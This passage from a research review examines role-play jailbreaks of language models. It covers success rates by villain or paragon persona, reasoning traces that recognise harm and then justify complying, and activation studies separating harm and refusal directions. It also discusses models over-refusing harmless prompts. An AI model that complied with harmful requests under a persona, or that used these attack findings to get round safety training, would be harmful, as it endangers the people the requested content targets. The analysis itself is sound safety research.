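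The table gives attack success rates for the requests alone and for the rewritten scenes. Doubao-1.5-pro-Character and CoSER-8B are models built for role-play.

| Model | Type | Request alone | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | Closed | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
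| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Open | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| CoSER-8B | Open | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Open | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Playing a paragon lowered compliance in seven of the eight models, and playing a villain raised it in seven, though by only about 2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Compliance rose most between flawed but good characters and egoists. Both closed models complied with more than three quarters of the requests when they played villains, so they were no safer in that role than most of the open ones.

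In several models, the character affected compliance more than the scene did. A villain's description alone raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 57.9% to 89.9%, and adding the scene lowered it to 86.0%. The scene had more effect on CoSER-8B, which complied with 3% of requests when given only the villain's description and 40% when also given the scene.

Because the team matched requests to characters, the villains might have received requests that models answer more readily. Two checks on Qwen3-32B make this unlikely. With no role to play, the model complied with 60% of the paragons' requests and 60% of the villains'. When the team swapped the two sets, the model complied with 18% of the villains' requests as a paragon and 59% of the paragons' requests as a villain. However, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because as a villain with its own requests, Qwen3-32B complied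 59% of the time in the swap test and 86% in the main test.

When a model playing Superman refuses to help with a fraud, it may be following its instructions to stay in character rather than its safety training. The same instruction-following will lead it to help when it plays Voldemort. This fits the competing-objectives explanation from Wei and colleagues.

The results also show that resistance can change greatly while the harmful goal stays the same. The published awareness scores cover only the villain scenes, so they don't show whether awareness changes along with resistance.

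### Awareness and compliance in the villain scenes

Four of the models have traces that the judge could read. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Traces that recognised harm | Harmful answers | Harmful answers when the trace recognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 4.0% | 0% to 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 86.0% | 79% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63.6% | 83.8% | 75% to 100% |
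| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 73.5% | 51% to 100% |

Qwen3-32B recognised harm in 66% of cases and complied in 86%. The published figures don't show how often it did both in the same case, but the two shares add up to 152%, so it must have done both in at least 52% of cases. The model therefore complied in at least 79% (52/66) of the cases where it recognised the harm in its trace.

This is good evidence that models can mention harm unprompted and then give a harmful answer anyway, but it doesn't show that every successful jailbreak works this way. DeepSeek-v3.2's traces showed no recognition of harm in 36.4% of cases. If the model complied in all of those cases, they would make up 43% of its harmful answers. The same calculation gives up to 40% for Qwen3-32B and 62% for Qwen3-8B.

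Qin and colleagues make the stronger claim that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the trace identifies the harm and then justifies complying. Their own results rule this out for the three models that usually complied. Even if every trace that recognised harm led to a harmful answer, at most 77% of any one model's harmful answers would follow a trace that recognised it. The figure may come from Qwen3-32B, since 92.0% of all its villain traces contained the justification, whether or not they mentioned harm.

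GPT-OSS-20B was the most aware and the most resistant of the four models, and it is so far from the others that it largely determines the result. The ordinary correlation between awareness and resistance, which takes distances into account, is 0.90, but the rank correlation is only 0.20. Among the other three models, the more aware ones complied more, so the rank correlation without GPT-OSS-20B is −1.

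Four models are too few to establish a relation in either direction, but the results within each model are more useful. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-v3.2 recognised harm in about two thirds of the villain scenes, but this rarely led them to refuse.

### What set GPT-OSS-20B apart

GPT-OSS-20B also mostly left the role. The judge scored role fidelity from 0 to 1, according to whether a reply kept the character's manner of speaking, kept the character's values and stayed in character when refusing. Averaged over all four moral levels, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.16 in the rewritten scenes, while the other seven models scored between 0.28 and 0.39. (The scale is hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 0.39 here but 0.95 when the team used what should be the same rubric to test MD-Shield, a defence they propose.)

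Across all eight models, those that stayed in character better also tended to give more harmful answers in the villain scenes, with a rank correlation of about 0.81 between role fidelity and compliance. Part of this correlation is built into the scoring, because a model that refuses on moral grounds while playing Voldemort has departed from the character's values. But it suggests that GPT-OSS-20B may have resisted because it wouldn't play the role, rather than because it was unusually good at recognising harm.

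A general tendency to refuse could also explain part of its resistance. MD-Trace can't be used to test this because it contains no harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested two of the same models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. GPT-OSS-20B refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts and 44.9% of the harmless ones, and Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of the harmful prompts and 6.0% of the harmless ones.

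GPT-OSS-20B separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better by the signal detection formulas, with a d′ of 0.76 against 0.43. The difference in c, the tendency not to refuse, was much larger, at −0.25 against 1.34. GPT-OSS-20B's resistance therefore probably comes more from its readiness to refuse than from better judgement. A tendency to treat requests as suspect may also have raised its awareness score.

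### Poor villains can still be harmful

If staying in character goes with compliance, models that play villains badly might be expected to resist better. Yi and colleagues tested how well leading models of 2025 portrayed 800 characters, 200 at each moral level, in scenes from fiction. A judging model looked for lapses in character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. With D for the sum of the severities, Dₘ for the worst single lapse and T for the number of turns the character speaks, the score is:

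S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

A character with two lapses, of severity 3 and 2, over six turns would score 3.1 (5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9). The models averaged 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. They lost the most points on villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. They often replaced scheming with simple aggression. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a quiet contest between two manipulators into a shouting match.

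Acting quality drops most between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is also where compliance with harmful requests jumps in MD-Trace. The two results are compatible because a model can portray Voldemort unconvincingly and still provide the harmful content. The scenes from fiction also weren't designed to obtain such content.

Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance as villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, fit this explanation, ranking between 10th and 16th of 18 as villains. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest, and other models from their developers complied with most of the villain requests in MD-Trace. This comparison is indirect because no model appears in both tests, but it gives little reason to treat playing villains badly as a sign of resistance to jailbreaks.

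### Borrowing an explanation from psychology

Qin and colleagues describe the mismatch between awareness and compliance with a theory of how people justify cruelty. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), Bandura argued that people's moral standards restrain them only when those standards are active, and that people have many ways to disengage them. The theory lists eight:

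- presenting the harm as serving a moral purpose
- giving it a milder name
- comparing it with something worse
- placing responsibility on an authority
- spreading responsibility across a group
- ignoring or minimising the consequences
- dehumanising the victims
- blaming the victims

The judge looked for versions of these in the villain traces. The first, which Qin and colleagues call moral justification, appeared in 89.9% of DeepSeek-v3.2's traces, 92.0% of Qwen3-32B's and 93.9% of Qwen3-8B's, but only 17.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's. Disregard of consequences, such as reasoning that a story can't cause harm, appeared in at most 8.1% of any model's traces.

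However, the label "moral justification" is misleading. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, a study of Chilean adolescents, gives the usual definition, in which people make harmful behaviour acceptable by representing it as serving moral values or purposes. The judge in MD-Trace instead looked for the argument that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. Staying in character is an instruction from the prompt rather than a moral purpose, so the finding is closer to "the role-play instruction appears in the trace as a reason for complying".

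That reading also makes the boundary between categories doubtful. Qin and colleagues found no displacement of responsibility in any of the four models. They count a model's claim to be following the prompt or carrying out the scenario as displacement of responsibility, but that is hard to distinguish from a claim that the role requires compliance. The judge's published instructions cover only three of the eight mechanisms, and displacement of responsibility isn't one of them. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a separate benchmark for harmful reasoning, avoids the overlap by using one category for adopting a persona and another for taking a charitable view of the user's intentions.

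The justification also appears in many traces that led to safe answers. It appeared in 93.9% of Qwen3-8B's traces, but the model gave harmful answers in only 73.5% of cases, so at least 20.4% of cases, or at least three quarters of those with safe answers, contained the justification. Because the justification appears in nearly every trace, its presence can't explain why some jailbreaks fail.

The full set of MD-Trace labels does give some information about whether a jailbreak succeeds. In Qwen3-32B, the labels would rank a successful jailbreak above a failed one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for a simple label of whether the model kept to its persona. Qin and colleagues present moral disengagement as a way of sorting what the traces contain and don't claim that models have human motives.

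Models also recognised risk and complied anyway in tests with a broader collection of jailbreak prompts, though their justifications differed. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), Mao, Zhang and colleagues gave several open reasoning models 2,000 harmful prompts and used another model to check whether their reasoning traces recognised the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the risk before complying. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

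Mao and colleagues sorted these cases by how the trace justified complying after recognising the harm. In 57% to 59%, the justification was that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, the trace reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless, for example as education. The rest involved faulty logic. Their scheme has no category for staying in character, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. But the results suggest that the prompt helps determine which justification appears, and that a model can recognise harm and still comply under several kinds of jailbreak.

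### Does the trace show what drives the answer?

A model's stated reason for complying may not have influenced whether it complied. To check for this, Qin and colleagues hid the final answers and had a separate judge predict from the reasoning traces alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the traces contain more than after-the-fact explanations.

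This audit shows that traces and answers agree, but not that the trace produced the answer. The model could already be set to comply when it finishes reading the prompt, and then write a trace that leads up to compliance. A judge could predict the answer from that trace just as accurately, even though the reasoning in it changed nothing. To test whether the trace affects the answer, researchers have to interrupt or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

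Ri and colleagues did this with four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut traces off at different points and had the model produce eight answers from each point. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome still is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when they are evenly split. After the first fifth of a trace, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95–5 split gives, so the rest of the trace seldom changed the outcome.

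They also looked for places where a trace switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one switch. For each switch, they generated 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The rest nearly always moved the answers towards the new stance.

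A villain trace contains this kind of switch when the model recognises harm and then decides to stay in character. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that the model would often have reached the same decision without the justification. They don't prove this for MD-Trace, because the study used general jailbreak prompts that didn't assign the model a character from the four moral levels. Running the same cut-and-continue test on the villain scenes would give more direct evidence.

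Models can also behave this way without writing a justification. Llama-3.1-70B writes no thinking trace, but its compliance was 41 points higher for egoists than for flawed but good characters, compared with 57 points for Qwen3-32B. Llama's compliance was 19 points lower for villains than for egoists, while Qwen3-32B's was slightly higher. The trace is still good evidence that a model can identify harm during a jailbreak, even if it is poor evidence of why the model complied.

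### Does thinking make jailbreaks easier?

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tested nine models with four types of jailbreak and found that, in most tests, models resisted less well when they thought before answering. If recognising harm in a trace reliably led to refusal, thinking should have helped them resist. The cleanest comparisons use Qwen3, because users can turn its thinking on and off without changing the model. The table gives some of these results for jailbreaks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, along with results from Mao and colleagues on their 2,000 harmful prompts.

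| Test | Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Qwen3-0.6B | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Yang | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| Yang | Qwen3-4B | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| Yang | Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

But thinking sometimes lowered the rate. It cut Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 75.6% to 55.2% for a jailbreak that shows the model an example of a harmful answer, and a closed Qwen model's rate from 38.3% to 29.2% in one test.

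Yang's larger differences call for more caution. The tests of DeepSeek's distilled models compare them with different, non-thinking models, so the rise also reflects differences in training. A worked example in the judge's instructions treats the trace as part of the answer, which could inflate the rates with thinking on if the trace contains harmful details but the final answer doesn't. For one jailbreak method, the published Qwen3 rates are almost identical on two different sets of requests, which may be a copying error.

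Yang also reports that about 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases typical of refusals, and concludes that the models recognised the questions as harmful. The list of phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!", so it would match many responses that show no recognition of harm. The trace labels from Mao and colleagues are better evidence for the same conclusion.

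Other tests differ on which models become less safe with thinking. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. The finding for mid-sized models conflicts with the results from Mao and colleagues. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that an attack spread over several turns succeeded 97% of the time on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking. But these are separately trained models, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

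Ri and colleagues also tested harmless prompts, which helps explain the disagreement. Turning thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. When the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B complied more and GPT-OSS-20B refused more, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Neither model improved on both kinds of prompt, so thinking mostly changed how readily the models refused.

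## Evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately

A verdict and a thinking trace are text the model writes, so neither proves that the model recognised the harm while it was preparing its answer. The numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt provide more direct evidence. Researchers need the weights to see these numbers, so they work with open models. The main studies use small models from 2023 and 2024.

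### Internal states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, which is the model's internal state at that token and layer. This state can reflect the text up to and including that token, but nothing after it. The final layer's state at the prompt's last token determines the first token of the reply.

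A direction is a list of the same length that describes one way in which states can differ. The usual way to find one is to record the states for two groups of prompts, at the same token position and layer, and subtract the averages:

harmfulness direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

If a state had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 1), the direction would be the difference, (4, 1). Researchers can measure how far a new request's state lies along this direction. They can also add the direction to a state while the model is running, which is called steering. Adding (4, 1) to a harmless request's state of (1, 2) gives (5, 3), which is close to the harmful average. Researchers can then check whether the reply changes too.

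Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Researchers can mislabel a direction they find by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the direction mixes the difference in harm with the difference in whether the model is about to refuse.

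The best-known early result is from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Removing that direction from a model's states is enough to jailbreak it, according to the summary in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later identified several refusal directions that work independently. Other researchers often used the direction Arditi and colleagues found as a measure of how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, but a direction that controls refusal needn't represent harm.

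### One signal for harm and one for refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the representations of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the user's turn is over. The models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers. The team therefore read the models' hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt.

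To find out what each place represents, they looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak. They then checked whether the state for each mistake was closer to the states for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had accepted.

| Mistake | Closer group at the last token of the request | Closer group at the last token of the prompt |
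|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of a request, a model's internal states group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful just before agreeing to it.

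The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the last token of the request with neighbouring tokens and reports that only the last token showed the harm pattern in every model. A study that reads the model's hidden state at a slightly later token could miss the pattern.

The forum version also raises an objection to the team's reading of the second position. The model may have accepted some harmful requests because it mistook them for harmless ones. The states at the end of the prompt would then still group by harm, as the model judged it. The team couldn't rule this out by observation alone, so they turned to steering.

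### Asking about harm while changing the state

Steering with either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, but that doesn't establish that they work independently. Wollschläger and colleagues show that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles.

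Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that recognises harm should then agree, where it would normally refuse. A direction that only triggers refusals should push the model towards "No", while one that represents harm should push it towards "Certainly".

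| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction therefore produces refusals when the model is answering a request and "Certainly" when it is judging one. Both effects are hard to explain unless the direction encodes information about harm itself.

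Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, because adding it leaves the answer at "No" when the model is asked whether a harmless request could cause harm. I find the result for the harmful request more informative, because there the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harm would have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". But the answer did change, which suggests that the refusal direction favours words like "No" whatever the question is.

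A LessWrong commenter, jamies, objected that answering "No" isn't refusing. The earlier steering experiment counted replies with phrases such as "Sorry" as refusals, while this one counted "No" answers. A model that was truly refusing would decline to answer the question, so the test might show the refusal direction failing to cause a refusal.

The team confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. They replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect, which is to bring out words that mean refusal in context. They said this may be shallower than deciding to decline, and left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining. When jamies asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the team said the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

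The objection weakens the claim that this direction represents refusal itself, but it hardly affects the claim about harm, because the switch from "No" to "Certainly" means the same thing under any definition of refusal.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then applied their method to three types of jailbreak: persuasion, ready-made templates, and strings of characters found by optimisation. The refusal signal fell for jailbreak prompts overall, and the harm signal stayed strong for only some of them.

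Persuasion is the clearest case in which a jailbroken model often still represents the request as harmful. The detector Latent Guard classifies a request by whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Among persuasion prompts that had already jailbroken Qwen2, one of the models tested, Latent Guard detected 75%, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%.

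Latent Guard reads the model's own internal signal of harm, so its score also gives a rough estimate of how often the model recognised the harm and complied anyway. It classified about three quarters of the persuasion prompts that worked on Qwen2 as harmful. It also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which shows that it wasn't flagging everything.

The harm signal also remained when the team retrained models to accept harmful requests. But *Behind Harmful Compliance* found that models retrained on example answers lost much of their ability to judge harm. These findings can both be true if the internal signal remains but the model no longer uses it when asked to judge harm. Nobody seems to have measured both the signal and the ability to judge harm in the same retrained model.

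Part of a model's representation of harm may form before safety training. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of a family of open models, took directions from late in pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. These directions could steer the finished chat model, though much less effectively than directions taken after further training. If a model learns about harm partly from ordinary text and learns to refuse later, it isn't surprising that it can represent the two separately.

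### Evidence that jailbreaks weaken the harm signal

Three other studies find that jailbreaks make a model's internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. This favours the explanation that jailbreaks work by preventing the model from recognising harm.

Ball and colleagues tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. They then subtracted each model's average internal state on the harmless requests from its average on the harmful ones, both taken at the marker that ends the user's turn. In most models, the states for successful jailbreak prompts matched this direction much less closely than the states for the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest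 in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B.

But the size of the drop in the harm signal didn't match how well a jailbreak worked. Asking for the answer as part of a set of poems and other writing tasks produced one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 30% on Qwen. A role-play prompt that casts the model as an amoral confidant produced a smaller drop on Qwen and succeeded 97% of the time. If jailbreaks worked mainly by hiding the harm, the more successful prompt should probably have produced the larger drop. Ball and colleagues accept that weakening the harm signal may not be the only mechanism.

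They also computed a "jailbreak vector" for each type of jailbreak, the average change in the model's state when that jailbreak is added to a request. Subtracting one type's vector from the model's state during successful jailbreaks of all types cut their success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length cut it only to between 57% and 71%. Very different jailbreaks therefore share some internal effect, which could equally be a weaker harm signal or a weaker refusal signal.

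Ding and colleagues compared the internal states of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when answering requests and when judging them. They used 100 harmless requests, 100 plain harmful ones and 100 jailbreak prompts, including nested scenarios and nested fiction. They recorded the final-layer state at each prompt's last token, then reduced the states to the two dimensions along which they varied most. Plain harmful and harmless requests fell on opposite sides of a line. Jailbreak prompts moved towards the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back towards the harmful side.

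The words that most influenced the models also differed between answering a prompt and judging it. Ding and colleagues deleted a prompt's words one at a time to find the 15 that most affected the output, then measured their overlap with the original harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.16 when Gemma and Qwen answered and 0.33 when they judged. In Llama, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. In a nested-fiction example, Llama gave most weight to words such as "create" and "summarize" when answering, and to "stealing" and "hacking" when judging.

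This is the best support so far for the idea that a model may be able to recognise the harm but not do so until someone asks, which verdicts alone couldn't exclude. However, the most influential words in the judging example also include "cannot" and "assist", which seem to come from an added instruction on how to refuse. Some of the movement back towards the harmful side could therefore be the model preparing to refuse rather than recognising the harm.

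The third study, *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and follows the signal through all the layers. The team trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) on AdvBench requests paired with harmless rewrites. In Llama 2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer onwards. The team then tested the probes on jailbreak prompts.

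The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in the early layers, but results varied in the later layers. In Llama 2-7B, they classified nested scenarios, nested fiction and an attack that encrypts the request as safe in every layer. They classified prompts from PAIR and from AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts automatically, as harmful in the later layers. The paper's example of a PAIR prompt casts the model as a character in a thriller, so both groups include fictional framings.

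He and colleagues also found a component of Llama 2-7B that promotes words of apology and refusal. It was only about 10% as active on nested fiction as on plain harmful requests, but more than 99% as active on PAIR prompts and optimised strings. The paper's general conclusion that every attack suppresses refusal components therefore doesn't fit its figures for this model. Some successful attacks produce replies that begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content, so the model's internal state measured before the first word of the reply can't fully explain how these attacks succeed.

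### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from where each team read the states.

| Study | Token position | Layers | Result for jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the request and last token of the prompt | Mainly middle | Refusal signal falls, harm signal stays strong for some types |
| Ball and colleagues | Marker that ends the user's turn | Middle | "Harm" signal falls in most models |
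| Ding and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Final | States move towards the harmless side |
| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | All | Some types look safe throughout, others look harmful in later layers |

The three studies that find a weaker harm signal all measure it at or near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal states reflect refusal. A successful jailbreak should change those states under either explanation, because the model is about to write something other than a refusal. This is especially true in the final layer, which Ding and colleagues used.

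The probes that He and colleagues used on Llama 2-7B may have measured whether the model was going to refuse. When they translated two of their three probe directions into words, the safe end gave "Sure" and "certain" and the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry", which are words for accepting and refusing. They instead take this result as confirmation that the direction represents safety.

Arditi and colleagues had already linked the end-of-turn marker to refusal, so Ball and colleagues repeated their own analysis with states averaged over every token of the request. The harm signal still fell, but by less in every model except MPT-7B. The first measurement therefore probably included some refusal signal, and the remaining drop may be a real loss of recognition.

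A model can also still recognise a prompt as harmful when its harm signal is weaker. If plain harmful requests average +10 on some scale and harmless ones −10, a jailbreak prompt at +4 has a much weaker signal but is still on the harmful side. Ball and colleagues' report that jailbreaks reduce the signal is therefore consistent with Zhao and colleagues' report that certain jailbreaks don't reverse it.

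Some of the difference is probably due to the type of attack. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training that joins the two signals, reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harm direction, the refusal direction or both before the reply begins. Persuasion seems mostly to suppress the refusal direction, at least in Qwen2. Nested fiction is the attack most likely to suppress the harm direction as well, since the probes in every layer classified it as safe.

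Nested fiction is also the attack whose prompts Llama-3.1-8B always labelled harmful when asked. Together, the two results suggest that asking a model whether a prompt is harmful brings out recognition that is otherwise missing or weak. I put only moderate weight on this because He and colleagues tested older Llama models and examined the internal states where refusal dominates.

The probes may also be unreliable because He and colleagues trained them on short, plain requests, then applied them to long prompts full of story or code. A probe could classify such a prompt as safe because it resembles an ordinary writing task, even if the model represents the request inside it as harmful. A fairer test would compare the prompt with a harmless request inside the same story or code, at the last token of the user's text.

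### When a stronger harm signal leads to refusal

Showing that the two signals are separate doesn't show how strongly one affects the other. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a more careful way of separating the directions. They first identified the components most important for refusal, then recorded states with these components switched on and off. In simplified form:

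harm = harmful requests (off) − harmless requests (off)

refusal = [harmful (on) − harmful (off)] − [harmless (on) − harmless (off)]

The first line compares harmful and harmless requests with the refusal components switched off, so the difference should contain little refusal. The second takes the effect of switching them on for harmful requests and subtracts the effect for harmless ones, which removes side effects common to both.

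The harm and refusal directions were strongly opposed in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In the deep layers, their similarity was close to that of random directions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an early reflex that gives way to separate signals. The opposition is puzzling, because a reflex from harm to refusal would suggest that the directions point the same way. The separation in the deep layers agrees better with Zhao and colleagues' findings.

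The team then strengthened the harm signal on 100 ambiguous prompts, half of them story prompts and half requests for instructions. One is a question about how to silence someone, which could mean getting a noisy person to be quiet or harming someone. The table shows how many prompts each model interpreted as harmful and how many it refused as a result.

| Model | Interpreted as harmful, no steering | Interpreted as harmful, stronger harm signal | Refused, stronger harm signal |
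|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 96 | 90 |

When a stronger harm signal changed Mistral's or Qwen's interpretation, the model nearly always refused. Llama rarely refused in such cases and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. Wu and colleagues make the general claim that changing the harm signal alters understanding without triggering refusal, but their results support this only for Llama. Even the Llama results may not show this clearly, because a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a grim story.

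Their other test of the claim is weaker. They switched off the refusal components and amplified the harm signal by up to 20 times, and the model never refused. This shows that the harm signal can't produce a refusal without those components, but it is weak evidence about an intact model, where the signal can reach them.

Models can also be made to refuse harmless prompts. Strengthening the refusal direction raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts from zero to 96% in one collection and 64% in another. The effect was smaller in Mistral (42% and 6%) and Qwen (18% and 28%).

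When they recognised a nested scenario as harmful, Llama-3.1-8B usually answered safely and Qwen2.5-7B rarely did. Yet of the two, Qwen is the one that reliably refuses when its harm signal is artificially strengthened. So the link from recognition to refusal can work well on ordinary prompts and still fail under a jailbreak. The fiction may interfere with the link, as Wei and colleagues' competing objectives would predict, or the artificial signal may have been much stronger than the one a nested scenario produces. Wu and colleagues didn't steer the models during role-play, the case that Chowdhury and colleagues examined.

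## Where role-play weakens the link between recognition and refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests inside the same role-plays. When a role-play succeeded, the models' internal states still separated the two at the text of the request, but much less at the start of the answer.

### Matched requests, plain and in role-play

The team took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and paired each with a harmless request of the same form. To give an invented example, a request for a letter that cheats a pensioner out of some savings would be paired with a request for a letter that invites the pensioner to lunch. The models received each request both on its own and inside each of four role-plays, all of which kept the request in ordinary words.

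The four models, all open-weight, were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.1 labelled each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or something else.

The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. Under role-play they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four role-plays. The parts of a role-play had much more effect together than separately, so no single part explained the drop.

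In most of the models, the plain prompts came with a system message and the role-play prompts didn't, which confounded the comparison. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, so removing one could lower refusal even without role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with the same system policy throughout. Refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, averaged over the three older models and both benchmarks, so the system message can't explain much of the drop.

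The rates of harmful answers are less certain than the refusal rates. In two of the role-plays on AdvBench, the judge also labelled 20% to 33% of replies to *harmless* requests as harmful. The role-plays may have led the models to produce unsafe material that nobody had requested, or the judge may have been too strict. The team couldn't tell which from the counts.

### One formula at two positions

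The measurements start from the difference between a model's average state on harmful requests and its average state on their harmless partners. Call this difference r for the plain requests and δ for the same requests inside a role-play. The score is:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two differences entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom does the same with r and itself, which gives the squared length of r. A score of 1 means the role-play left the original difference at full strength, 0 means none of it remains in that direction, and a negative score means it has reversed.

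Chowdhury and colleagues call this score harmfulness retention when they calculate it at the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they calculate it at the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were these:

| Position | Prompt | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Plain | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) |
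| Request | Role-play | (8, 7) | (5, 5) | (3, 2) |
| Start of the answer | Plain | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Start of the answer | Role-play | (7, 2) | (6, 2) | (1, 0) |

Harmfulness retention = (3×4 + 2×2) / (4² + 2²) = 16/20 = 0.80

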